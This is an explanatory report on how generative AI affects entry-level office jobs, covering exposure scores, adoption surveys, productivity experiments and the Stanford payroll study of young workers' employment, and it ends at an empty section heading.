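# Generative AI, tool skills and entry-level jobs: the evidence now and from earlier digital tools

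## What an entry-level job is, and what tool fluency means

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that produces text, computer code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the summer of 2026 about half of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally. Since that release, economists have argued about whether the software shrinks or changes the jobs in which people begin their careers, especially office jobs that consist largely of handling information, and whether skill with it helps beginners get those jobs.

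A manager at a market-research firm might ask a junior analyst, a year out of university, whether a client should open shops in Poland. The analyst looks up rents and household incomes, copies them into a spreadsheet, notices that two sources cover different years, fixes the mismatch, and drafts a one-page summary for the manager to correct. An AI assistant can now do a version of each step in minutes. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, written for the polling firm Gallup, Kemp (2026) found that frequent AI users say they now spend less time searching and writing, which take up most of this analyst's day. Most of those users reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

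The effect on the analyst's job is unclear. The manager might ask the AI assistant the question directly and never fill the post. Or the firm might look for an analyst who uses the assistant well, and pay that person more. It might also hire fewer analysts for a few years and later have nobody to promote.

### Who counts as a beginner

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no work experience. Hardly any large datasets record whether a job fits this definition, so researchers use indirect measures. An employer's payroll file, for example, usually lists a worker's birth date, wage and job title, but not their previous work.

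Studies usually define entry-level workers by age, most often 22 to 25, the years just after a four-year degree. This definition misses the 19-year-old who went straight from school to a call centre and the 38-year-old nurse who has retrained as a programmer, but includes the 25-year-old with six years of experience. It also includes many jobs that nobody would call the start of a career, such as a 23-year-old graduate's job waiting tables, so it helps to look at occupation and age together. The number of employed 22-to-25-year-olds can also change for reasons unrelated to the jobs themselves, such as the size of a birth cohort or a rise in the share of graduates who stay on for a master's degree.

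Job advertisements that ask for little experience come closer to the definition, because there the employer states the requirement. But an advertisement only describes whom an employer would like to hire. One advertisement can lead to thirty hires or none, and a firm that recruits through internships and campus visits may never post one. Employers also change their requirements. The economists Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance compared online advertisements in the United States after the 2008 recession and found that employers asked for more education and experience where unemployed workers were plentiful. A drop in advertisements for beginners can therefore mean that employers have become choosier while the work has stayed the same.

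Some researchers instead identify entry-level jobs by title, searching CVs and online profiles for words like "junior", "trainee" or "assistant". But the same title can mean different things at different employers. An associate outranks an analyst at an investment bank but may work the till in a shop. Online profiles are also scarcer outside office work, so counts based on them mostly cover white-collar beginners.

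These measures have different faults, so if young workers' employment, advertisements for beginners and junior titles all fall in the same occupations at the same time, a flaw in one measure is unlikely to be the explanation.

### Ports of entry

The economists Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore gave the classic explanation of why the first job matters in their 1971 book *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis*. They argued that many firms hire outsiders only for a few low-level jobs, called "ports of entry", and fill the posts above them from within, under their own rules about pay, promotion and seniority. In their account, much of what a worker needs to know is particular to the firm and is learned from colleagues on the job. Having paid for that learning, the firm wants to keep the worker, and the prospect of promotion gives the worker a reason to stay.

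On this account, a junior analyst's job is worth more than its salary, because most of the firm's senior analysts and managers came through it. If the firm stops hiring junior analysts, outsiders also lose their route to the jobs above, and the firm has to find its future managers some other way.

Few firms are as closed to outsiders above the bottom level as the model is. In a 1994 study, George Baker, Michael Gibbs and Bengt Holmstrom examined twenty years of personnel records from one American service company. The company filled its bottom level almost entirely from outside, as in the model, but it also hired substantial numbers of outsiders at the levels above, so a port of entry is a matter of degree. Firms as a whole still have to hire beginners, though, because the experienced analyst whom one firm hires from outside had a first job somewhere else.

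### Tool fluency

Tool fluency is the ability to do useful work with a general information tool, such as a spreadsheet, a search engine or an AI assistant. It includes knowing what to ask for, noticing when the result is wrong, and knowing when the tool doesn't suit the task. It is separate from knowledge of the subject. For example, spreadsheet fluency lets an accountant quickly turn knowledge of accounting into a working budget.

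For some workers, operating the tool is the job. Employers paid copy typists, for example, to type up other people's words quickly and accurately. Once managers began typing their own letters, typing became more common than ever, but employers had less need for typists. An occupation built on a tool can disappear even as skill with that tool spreads through the whole workforce.

Many office jobs require applicants to know certain tools already. An advertisement for an administrative assistant lists spreadsheets among its requirements, although they are only part of the job, and employers screen out applicants who cannot use them. Employers don't need to pay extra for the skill because the other applicants have it too. Fluency therefore brings a beginner no visible gain, even though they would have much less chance of being hired without it.

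A tool can also make other skills worth more. Someone who understands what affects a retailer's profits can use a spreadsheet to test ten explanations for a fall in the time it took to test one by hand. Without that understanding, they may only reach wrong answers faster. We would expect a skill premium in such cases, meaning extra pay or a better chance of an interview for having a skill. But the premium is also hardest to measure in these cases, because people who are good with the tool tend to be good at the underlying work, and employers pay for the two together.

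An AI assistant fits all of these descriptions in one job or another. Unlike a spreadsheet, which someone who understands the problem must first set up, it can take the manager's question as it stands and return a finished page. Its use can therefore be automating, where AI does the task in the worker's place, or complementary, where it helps a worker who still does the task. The analyst can do both in one afternoon. Pasting in the manager's question and forwarding the reply is automating use, and an analyst who does only that is hard to justify employing, since the manager could do the same. Writing the summary and then asking the assistant to look for weaknesses in it is complementary use.

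### Terms for reading the employment evidence

Hires are people starting jobs, and separations are people leaving them for any reason, whether they resign, retire or lose their jobs. Suppose the market-research firm has 20 junior analysts, of whom eight leave in a normal year and are replaced by eight newcomers. If eight leave as usual one year but the firm hires only four, it ends the year with 16 analysts without having dismissed anyone.

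This matters when the evidence is a count of layoffs. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that the total includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Beginners are by definition people looking to be hired, so a layoff count leaves out most of what could happen to them. The count may also be too high, since a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

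AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or is observed doing. Researchers build the scores from lists of an occupation's tasks or from records of what people use AI for. Customer-service agents score high and roofers score low. A high score does not show that a given employer has bought or used AI. An adopting firm is one that a survey, its own job advertisements or its records show to be using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of businesses in the US information sector, which includes publishing, software and broadcasting, were using AI in early May 2026, so a study that treated the entire sector as users would have been wrong about most of its businesses.

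A relative employment gap is how far a group's employment falls below the level it would have reached had it grown like a comparison group. Suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations. Four years later, there are 99 in the exposed group and 110 in the other. The gap is 10%, because 99 is 10% below 110, but the exposed group has only one fewer job. Had the exposed group grown to 104, the gap would still be about 5%, even though its employment had risen. The best-known recent figure is a gap of this kind. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that put employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 19% below its expected level, which does not mean that one in five of these workers lost a job.

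Selection is the problem that people or firms with a tool differ from others in other ways, so a difference in outcomes may not be due to the tool. Using Gallup data, Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already. Crediting AI with the whole difference in job quality between users and non-users would therefore be a mistake, because some of that difference came before they used AI. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found higher use at younger and more productive firms, which might well hire differently even without AI.

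### How many workers and firms use AI

The share of workers counted as AI users depends mostly on how often they have to use it to be counted. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running tracker based on a random sample. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put the same figures at 10%, 23% and 45% a year earlier. Daily use was heavily concentrated in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and no other industry passed 17%.

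Other surveys give similar figures when their definitions are similar. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, a narrower question than Gallup's. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports 45.2% for May from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The tracker also estimates that generative AI took up only 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them. If users work about as many hours as everybody else, they spend on average roughly a seventh of their working week with it. So the headline "half of workers use AI" is accurate, but most working time may still be going on much as before.

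Estimates for firms vary much more. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any of their functions in the previous two weeks. Between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. The latest figure, which Lichtenberg takes from Goldman Sachs's tracker of the survey, is 25.0%, with 28.2% expecting to use AI within six months. Yotzov and colleagues, who surveyed executives, found 69%. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but those data come from customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Firms that buy expense software are probably quicker than most to buy other software.

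Firm size explains a good part of the remaining gap between the Census Bureau's figure of a quarter of businesses using AI and Gallup's finding that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated it. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every business equally, but large firms use AI more and employ more people. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. The questions also differ. An employee may say yes because the company bought a licence last year, while the Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks.

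Changes in the survey's wording also make its results hard to compare over time. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded tasks like drafting emails. Under that wording, only around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months (Federal Reserve, 2026). Among the largest firms, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, largely because the question had changed. On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the bureau began to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25.0% probably rests on answers to that version. It is just above the earlier readings, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people.

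Good figures on young workers are scarcer. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults online in the summer of 2026. The sample was not random but was weighted to match the population. Among the workers surveyed, 45% used AI for work at least monthly. Among workers aged 18 to 24, 25% used it that often and said it saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 39% at ages 25 to 44 and 28% at 45 to 64. These age-group figures leave out young workers who use AI every day but save no time.

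Young workers are not necessarily behind with AI tools. Those aged 18 to 24 include many students and people who work in shops and restaurants, and the share who save time with AI is 20% in hospitality and service jobs, compared with 74% in information technology. AI use also rises with education, with 74% of workers with a graduate degree using it monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. A 23-year-old analyst may therefore be very different from the average worker in that age group.

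Lazer and colleagues also found that about 27% of workers aged 18 to 24 expect AI to have only a negative impact on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 64. Across all ages, 22% of workers who say they have limited experience and usually follow instructions expect this, compared with 9% of those who set strategy for their organisation.

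## How AI replaces or assists a beginner's tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how a new tool affects each one. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out this approach in 2003 to explain what computers had done to American jobs. Programmers had to write down rules for a task before a computer could do it. Computers therefore took over routine work, such as adding up columns of figures, and made people more productive at work that nobody could reduce to rules, such as running a department.

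Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later worked out what this implies for employment. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it lose that work. But the product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and the firm needs more people for the tasks the machine can't do. Firms also invent new tasks for people over time. In this account, the worst case for workers is a machine that costs only slightly less than they do, because it takes their tasks while hardly lowering prices.

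The junior analyst at the market-research firm might spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week finding and copying figures, 12 drafting, 6 checking that sources agree and 6 talking to colleagues and clients. If an AI assistant took over the finding and copying and halved the drafting time, the same output would take the analyst 18 hours. The firm could then give each analyst twice as many clients, or keep its current clients and employ half as many analysts. To predict which, we need to know how many more reports clients would buy at a lower price, and whether a beginner can do the remaining work.

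### Scoring an occupation's exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the most widely cited exposure score. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and, separately, the model GPT-4 then labelled the work. A task has direct exposure if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It has exposure through software if a chatbot alone could not do that but a program built around one could. All other tasks have no exposure. The occupation's score is then:

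exposure = share of tasks with direct exposure + 0.5 × share with exposure through software

A clerk might have ten tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for four of them, such as answering routine emails. Another three, such as updating customer records, would need a chatbot connected to the firm's database. The last three, such as greeting visitors, have no exposure. The clerk's exposure score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, because Eloundou and colleagues gave half weight to tasks that need extra software, which a firm has to invest in first. Without those tasks the score would be 0.4, and at full weight it would be 0.7. Firms can now buy AI agents that work inside email and databases, and 0.7 may be the better score for those that have.

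O\*NET also marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and the published scores usually give core tasks double weight. If the clerk's four directly exposed tasks were supplemental and the other six were core, the score would fall to 0.44. If the labels were reversed, it would be 0.68. The score therefore depends a good deal on someone's judgement about which tasks are core to a clerk's job.

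The labels are also uncertain. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed only about two-thirds of the time when distinguishing all three kinds of task. The raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the occupations, and one version of the method gave barbers a fairly high score. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) adds that the method's limits compound one another, since the raters judged a 2023 model against an American list of tasks, one task at a time.

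Employers also change what a job contains. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) scored 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to generative AI, based on the tasks each described. From the third quarter of 2023, average exposure fell. About half of the fall came from employers advertising fewer jobs in highly exposed occupations, and 39% came from changes in the tasks listed for the same occupations. Both changes mattered for junior jobs, but a fixed score for each occupation doesn't capture the second.

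O\*NET sorts occupations into five levels by how much preparation they need. Eloundou and colleagues found that none of the workers at the lowest level, and 6% of those at the next, were in occupations that scored above 0.5. At the fourth level, which includes many of the jobs graduates go into, the share was 34.5%. It therefore makes sense to look for effects on young workers among junior analysts and programmers before shop assistants.

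### What people actually use AI for

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately made no distinction in their score between time savings that help workers and those that replace them. If AI halves the time for half of a clerk's tasks, the score is the same whether the clerk takes on more work or loses the job.

The Economic Index from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, matches samples of conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks, so an occupation ranks high if people actually use Claude for its work. Anthropic also sorts the conversations into automating and complementary use, and counts asking Claude for an explanation as complementary.

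Automating use had overtaken complementary use on the Claude.ai chat service by August 2025, but complementary use was ahead again in November, Anthropic (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the complementary share rose slightly again in February 2026, both in the chat service and in traffic from other companies' software. These records cover one company's users, who may do different work from people who use ChatGPT or Gemini.

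A more basic problem with reading the labels as good or bad news for beginners is that they describe only the person using the AI. Suppose the manager at the market-research firm spends an hour with Claude improving the summary on Poland. This counts as complementary use because the manager works on the task throughout, but the junior analyst who would have written the summary has lost that work. AI could therefore be replacing beginners even if a high share of use is complementary, provided most of the users are the beginners' bosses.

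Even so, the distinction seems to capture a real difference. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that the declines in young workers' employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks.

### Why beginners' work might go first

New graduates mostly know what courses and textbooks teach, such as how to calculate a growth rate, how to lay out a report, or the syntax of a programming language. This knowledge is largely codified, meaning that somebody has written it down. Senior analysts have it too, but much of what they know is tacit, meaning that people pick it up by doing the work. They know, for example, which client never reads past the first page and which supplier's figures are usually a year out of date.

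Language models learn from text, so they should be better at the graduate's part of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest this as one possible reason why employment of the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI fell behind while that of older colleagues did not. They add that AI may be taking over the checkable, process-heavy work that used to justify employing beginners. A manager can give work to an unreliable assistant, human or AI, as long as mistakes are easy to spot. For example, checking a table of Polish rents against its source takes two minutes, but it may take three years to show that a recommendation to stay out of Poland was wrong.

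This argument is plausible, but the line between codified and tacit knowledge is less firm than the argument suggests. Earlier computers needed explicit rules, whereas a model trained on examples can learn a skill that nobody has spelled out, if people left records of using it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant for customer-support agents that appeared to pass the habits of the best agents on to the others. The best agents' skill was tacit, but they had used it in typed chats, which left a record. If firms record more meetings and keep more of their senior staff's corrections, experienced workers may have less protection than the argument implies.

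It also applies only to some beginners. An apprentice electrician or a trainee nurse learns by doing from the first weeks, and little of that work involves text.

### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Earlier versions of the task model imply that two occupations that lose similar tasks to computers should fare similarly. Autor and Neil Thompson revise the model in *Expertise* (2025), arguing that how an occupation fares depends on how hard the lost tasks were compared with the rest of the job.

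They assume that the tasks left in a job stay together, so whoever holds the job must be able to do all of them. They also assume that people who can do hard tasks can do easy ones, but not the other way round. Under these assumptions, if a tool removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls compared with other occupations. If the tool removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

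Their main example is two office jobs that both lost routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept solving problems in the accounts. The number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, such as checking that stock met specifications and calculating prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking. The number of these clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

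To test the idea on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions instead of relying on their own opinion of each job. They classed a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday English and belong to one specialist field. They compared the task lists from 1977 and 2018 and looked at pay and employment in 303 occupations. As the model predicts, pay rose and employment tended to fall where the remaining tasks had become more expert. Much else changed in American offices over those four decades, so the pattern supports the model but does not rule out other causes. For the accounting clerks, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation, that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer.

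The model groups people by occupation. Extending it to career stages is a further step, but a natural one, because in many offices junior jobs consist of the easy tasks. If AI looks things up and writes first drafts, the analyst is left to judge whether a draft is right, and a firm may decide that a new graduate can't do that yet. The entry requirement then rises, even though no one intended it to. When AI does the hard part, as when a customer support tool suggests the answer an experienced agent would give, the requirement falls and a beginner can take the job sooner.

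### When cheaper work means more work

Higher productivity means each report or program takes fewer hours. Whether total hours fall depends on how many more reports or programs customers buy when the price drops. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose the market-research firm sells 100 reports that take 10 hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. AI cuts the time per report by 20%, to 8 hours, and competition forces the firm to cut its price by 20% too. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales rise to about 112 reports, which take 894 hours, so labour falls by about 11%. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise to about 140 reports, which take 1,118 hours, so labour rises by about 12%. The hours needed are multiplied by 0.8 raised to the power of one minus the elasticity, so they stay the same when the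 elasticity is 1.

This result depends on the assumption that prices follow costs. If the firm keeps its old price and takes the saving as profit, it sells no more reports than before, and labour falls by the full 20%. The calculation also doesn't separate beginners' hours from those of senior staff. Total hours could rise by 12% while beginners' hours fell, if AI did the beginners' part of the work and the extra reports all needed a senior analyst.

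Nobody knows how much demand for most office work would grow if the work became cheaper, though we can guess in some cases. A company has to file one set of annual accounts however cheap accountants become. Demand for software seems to have more room to grow, because many firms have work they would automate if programmers cost less. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that although the number of new apps across four of the largest app marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, sharply on two and hardly at all on one, total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any. These marketplaces don't include software that companies write for their own use, where cheaper programming may matter more.

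### Who gains most in experiments

The early experiments mostly found that AI helps the least experienced and least skilled workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company, which gave agents an assistant built on GPT-3 at different times. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents, and those with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months. The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but it tested technology that is now several generations old.

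*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an early 2023 experiment in which 453 graduate professionals did two short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails. A random half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40% and graders' marks rose by 18%. Both low and high scorers on the first task finished faster, but only the low scorers got better marks. A person's first mark also predicted the second less well with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 without it.

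Inequality fell largely because most people were handing in ChatGPT's work. A third submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited it spent about three minutes doing so on average, with no visible effect on their marks. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and people who had used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output.

Newer and larger trials have often found the same narrowing. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an online experiment in Argentina in late 2025 with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information and wrote a reply diagnosing a business problem. A randomly chosen group had an assistant running on GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard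 deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the less educated, but with it the gap was 0.14. The less educated participants with AI also scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the more educated participants without it, which an employer could read as a reason to stop insisting on degrees.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some customer-service agents at the online retailer Alibaba an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents whose earlier customer ratings were low improved most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. The best agents handled several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted how they switched between them, since they were away from each chat for longer. On average, customers were happier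 but no less likely to return with the same problem, so some of the improvement may have come from the agents' manner more than from better solutions.

In programming, studies conflict on which developers gain most from AI. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an early coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and less experienced developers gained more. Demirer and colleagues compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types, and by 180% once developers had also adopted agents that write whole programs. Less active developers gained more. But in another study that Cruces and colleagues cite, covering more than 160,000 developers, experienced developers got most of the gains and early-career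 developers gained little.

There are other exceptions. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) describes an internal trial at Google in which AI tools cut the time for a programming task by 21%, and the more experienced developers seemed to benefit more. An AI business adviser for 640 small-business owners in Kenya had no significant average effect, but owners who had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those who had been doing badly did 8% to 10% worse. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower on projects they knew well, even though they believed the tools had sped them up. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is best treated as a finding about the tools of that time.

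Differences in the task seem to explain part of the disagreement. In the studies where weaker workers gained most, somebody else had usually defined the problem, and a decent answer was recognisable. For example, a customer had a complaint, or a boss had sent an email with the documents attached. The Kenyan shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and whether the advice suits the shop, and one with poor business judgment may follow bad advice. Directing a coding agent is in some ways more like the shopkeeper's task. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Schulz wrote for Cursor, a company that sells such an agent, reports that experienced developers plan more before they start and appear more proficient with it. Cursor has an interest in making its product look good, but the finding fits this comparison.

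The studies also disagree partly because they define weaker workers differently. The Argentine participants were less educated but not necessarily new to work, Alibaba's weaker agents were those with poor ratings, and a developer with little activity on GitHub may be a veteran who mostly writes private code. The customer-support study and the three field experiments with developers measured experience directly, but all of them tested early tools. There is still little experimental evidence on how much beginners gain from the agents of late 2026.

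In trials, researchers also decide who gets the tool and often show people how to use it. In ordinary offices, managers use AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff, according to a survey that Imas cites. A beginner may therefore gain less overall, even if they would gain more from each use.

### Why a tool that helps beginners could reduce their hiring

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* finds in payroll data that employment has fallen behind among the youngest workers in exposed occupations but not among experienced ones. Yet if AI raises a novice's output and does little for an expert's, cost alone should favor hiring novices. Suppose a new support agent costs $20 an hour and resolves two problems, while an experienced one costs $30 and resolves three. Both cost $10 a problem. An AI assistant that makes the novice 30% faster cuts the novice's cost to $7.69 a problem and leaves the expert's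 at $10. A firm that considered only these costs would hire more novices and fewer experienced agents.

The effect on jobs may depend partly on the volume of work. If the number of customer problems stays the same and each agent resolves 30% more, 77 agents can do the work that used to take 100. If the firm makes that cut by hiring fewer people, it falls on job applicants.

The more troubling explanation comes from Noy and Zhang's findings on editing. Weak writers gained most because ChatGPT's draft was much better than their own, and they added almost nothing to it. But then a manager could ask ChatGPT for the draft directly. The novice's calculated cost of $7.69 assumes that the firm needs a novice for the task, which the trial could not test because it assigned the task to every participant. Noy and Zhang asked whether one senior advertising manager guiding ChatGPT would do better than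 ten junior advertisers writing prompts and editing the output. Their experiment could not answer this because it compared individuals with and without AI, while a firm chooses between teams.

Demirer and colleagues found that software developers who had adopted all the kinds of coding tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many finished releases. They attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing and approving changes, and estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at those steps. If review is the bottleneck, a team gains little from another beginner who mainly writes more code and a good deal from another person who can review it, usually a senior developer.

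AI can also take over the easy part of a job before a beginner gets to do it. Customers who contact Alibaba's service already talk to a chatbot first, and only those it can't help reach a human agent, so the agents in the experiment were handling the problems that remained. The same company can use a chatbot for the simple problems novices used to start on, which gives it less reason to hire them, and an assistant that helps novices with the harder ones, which gives it more.

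Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on wages or hiring, so they could not see what the software company did next. They thought it might employ more novices, since each was now more productive. They also thought firms might build better systems that needed no agents.

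## Employment and hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Payroll records can help show whether firms have hired more or fewer beginners since AI assistants arrived. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published the study in August 2025 and a year later extended it to June 2026.

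### The payroll study

The researchers kept only firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. That left between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, all full-time and under 70. Using a fixed set of firms (a balanced panel) keeps the employee count from rising whenever ADP gains a client. It also leaves out new firms and firms that have closed, but the results were similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave.

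ADP had no job title for roughly 30% of the sample. When possible, the researchers used the same worker's occupation from another month. They then ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score, using GPT-4's labels, and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer-service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

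Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 430 in the other three. By June 2026, the exposed occupations employed about 507 workers in this age group and the others 473. Had the exposed occupations grown by 10%, as the others did, they would have employed 627, or 120 more. Just over half of that gap is the fall from 570 to 507, and the rest is growth that didn't happen. The total fell only from 1,000 to about 980, so most of the change doesn't show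 in a count of all young workers.

The two counts cover mostly different people, because somebody who was 23 in November 2022 was 26 or 27 by June 2026 and had left the age group. The 11% fall therefore means that fewer people in the later group held these jobs, not that 11% of the young workers of 2022 lost theirs.

### How the headline number changed

The 2025 versions of the study had different headline figures: 13% with data to July and 16% with data to September. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explained in November 2025 that the 16% came from a regression that controlled for shocks to each firm. If a bank cut every type of job by the same percentage in a bad year, the cut would not make exposed jobs look worse in the regression.

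The 19% is the simple ratio, without that adjustment. By the same ratio, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in about a year. Reading 13%, 16% and 19% as a single trend overstates the rise.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen prefer the ratio because it requires no modelling choices. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new version, they report that the firm-level estimates became more sensitive to such choices after they improved their data processing. Those estimates still point to a decline, but less precisely than in 2025. The headline figure is now easier to understand, but it no longer accounts for problems that affect a whole firm.

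### Older workers, hiring and pay

Employment as a whole held up, and the most exposed jobs do not appear to have suffered mass displacement. In the ADP sample, total employment grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The Dallas Fed, which counted by sector and used a different exposure index, found a 1% fall since late 2022 in the most exposed tenth of sectors.

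The gap also shrinks quickly with age. The researchers compared employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, using firms they could follow from 2018. The difference was 18 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25, 5 points at ages 26 to 30 and 1 point at 31 to 34. The last two were not distinguishable from zero. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, roughly as much as young workers' employment in the less exposed ones. A general slump in exposed occupations would have hurt these older workers too.

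The gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations opened through hiring. Since 2022, hires and separations have slowed at every age and level of exposure. Young workers' separations slowed at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth, but their hiring slowed more in the most exposed fifth. These figures suggest that a 24-year-old already in an exposed job is no more likely to leave it than before, and that the change affects people trying to get one.

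The researchers also tested whether it matters how people use AI in an occupation. Using Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, they entered total use, automating use and complementary use into one regression. Occupations with one standard deviation more automating use had employment growth about 10 points lower among 22-to-25-year-olds. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 2 at older ages. With newer Claude data, the difference for the youngest group was 8 points. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

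This is the study's most direct evidence that AI contributed to the decline, since there is no obvious reason a general slowdown in office hiring would follow how people use Claude, but it is still a correlation across occupations. The researchers also scored occupations by how much they rely on codified knowledge, and found slower employment growth for young workers in those that rely on it heavily. That relationship was no longer statistically significant when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, so it is weak evidence that AI takes over what people learn from textbooks.

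Base pay hardly changed. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Pay for people who stayed with their employer grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to the young. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay should rise if a tool removes the easy tasks from a job and fall if it removes the hard ones. Both could be happening in different occupations and cancelling out, or employers may be slow to change pay. ADP's measure also excludes bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI.

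### What the monthly updates add

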